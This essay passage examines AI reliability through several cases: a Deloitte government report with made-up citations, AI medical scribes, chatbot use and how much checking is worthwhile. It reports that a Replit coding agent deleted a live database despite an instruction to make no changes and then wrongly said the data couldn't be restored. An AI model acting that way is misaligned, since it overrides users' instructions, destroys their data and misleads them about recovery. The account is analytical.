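In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government. The report, on a computer system that penalizes welfare recipients, cited academic works that didn't exist and included a made-up quotation from a judge. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o model. The department said the report's recommendations still stood.

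The department had published the report without noticing the fabrications, which an outside academic later exposed. Clients often hire consultants because they lack the expertise to do the work themselves, so they may also lack the expertise to check it. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) describes AI hallucinations in a report by a large consultancy other than Deloitte.

An agent can do damage before anyone reads its output. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrote that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently.

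Replit's chief executive apologized and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. This protection works even if the model doesn't become more reliable, because an agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it. Employers can limit many other risky actions in the same way, for example by having a person approve any payment above a set amount.

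Language models' faulty actions may now cause more trouble than their false statements. ChatSee, an AI vendor, examined 10,000 recorded failures and classed fewer than 10% of them as hallucinations. However, one vendor's sample may not be representative, and people are more likely to record a deleted database than an unnoticed false figure.

### Benefit and error in doctors' notes

Medical note-taking is one of the few fields in which researchers have measured the benefits and errors of AI together. Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI tools or to neither (*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, *NEJM AI*). The tools record a conversation with a patient and draft notes for the doctor to correct. One tool reduced the time doctors spent on notes by about 9.5% compared with the group that had no tool, and the other made no clear difference.

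The doctors reported that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies, and the trial recorded one mild safety incident. The tools were therefore still usable despite their errors, but a time saving of less than 10% is modest for software that writes the first draft. Reading and correcting the drafts presumably used up some of the time saved.

Drafting medical notes suits AI unusually well because the doctor has just heard the conversation and can check most of the draft from memory. But the error figures depend on what the doctors noticed, and a missing symptom is easier to overlook than a wrong drug name.

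### What wide use can show

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that seeking information made up about 24% of use by mid-2025, up from 14% a year earlier. The Reuters Institute found that 10% of the people it surveyed in 2026 used chatbots for news, and the British regulator Ofcom put the figure at one in five Britons, according to Ponsford (2026), in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*.

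People probably wouldn't keep asking chatbots questions in such large numbers if the answers were useless to them, but useful answers can still be unreliable. If a correct answer saves someone $2 worth of time and a wrong one costs $5, using the model unchecked is worthwhile on average as long as it is right more than 71% of the time. Hundreds of millions of people could sensibly ask a chatbot about films and recipes at error rates that would be unacceptable in accounting.

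Users may also check the answers that matter to them, but most don't seem to do so through the sources a chatbot provides. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Some of the others may know the subject well enough to spot a mistake, but those who don't may never find out that an answer was wrong, and so have no reason to stop using the chatbot.

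Lawyers are a better test, because mistakes in their work are expensive and most of them must have heard about the sanctions. Their growing use of AI suggests that it helps them even after counting the time they spend checking it. But some may have decided that not checking is worth the risk. If an unchecked brief had a one in 100 chance of leading to a $3,000 penalty, the expected cost to the lawyer would be $30, less than the value of one saved hour. The client, who could lose the case, would need a far more reliable brief.
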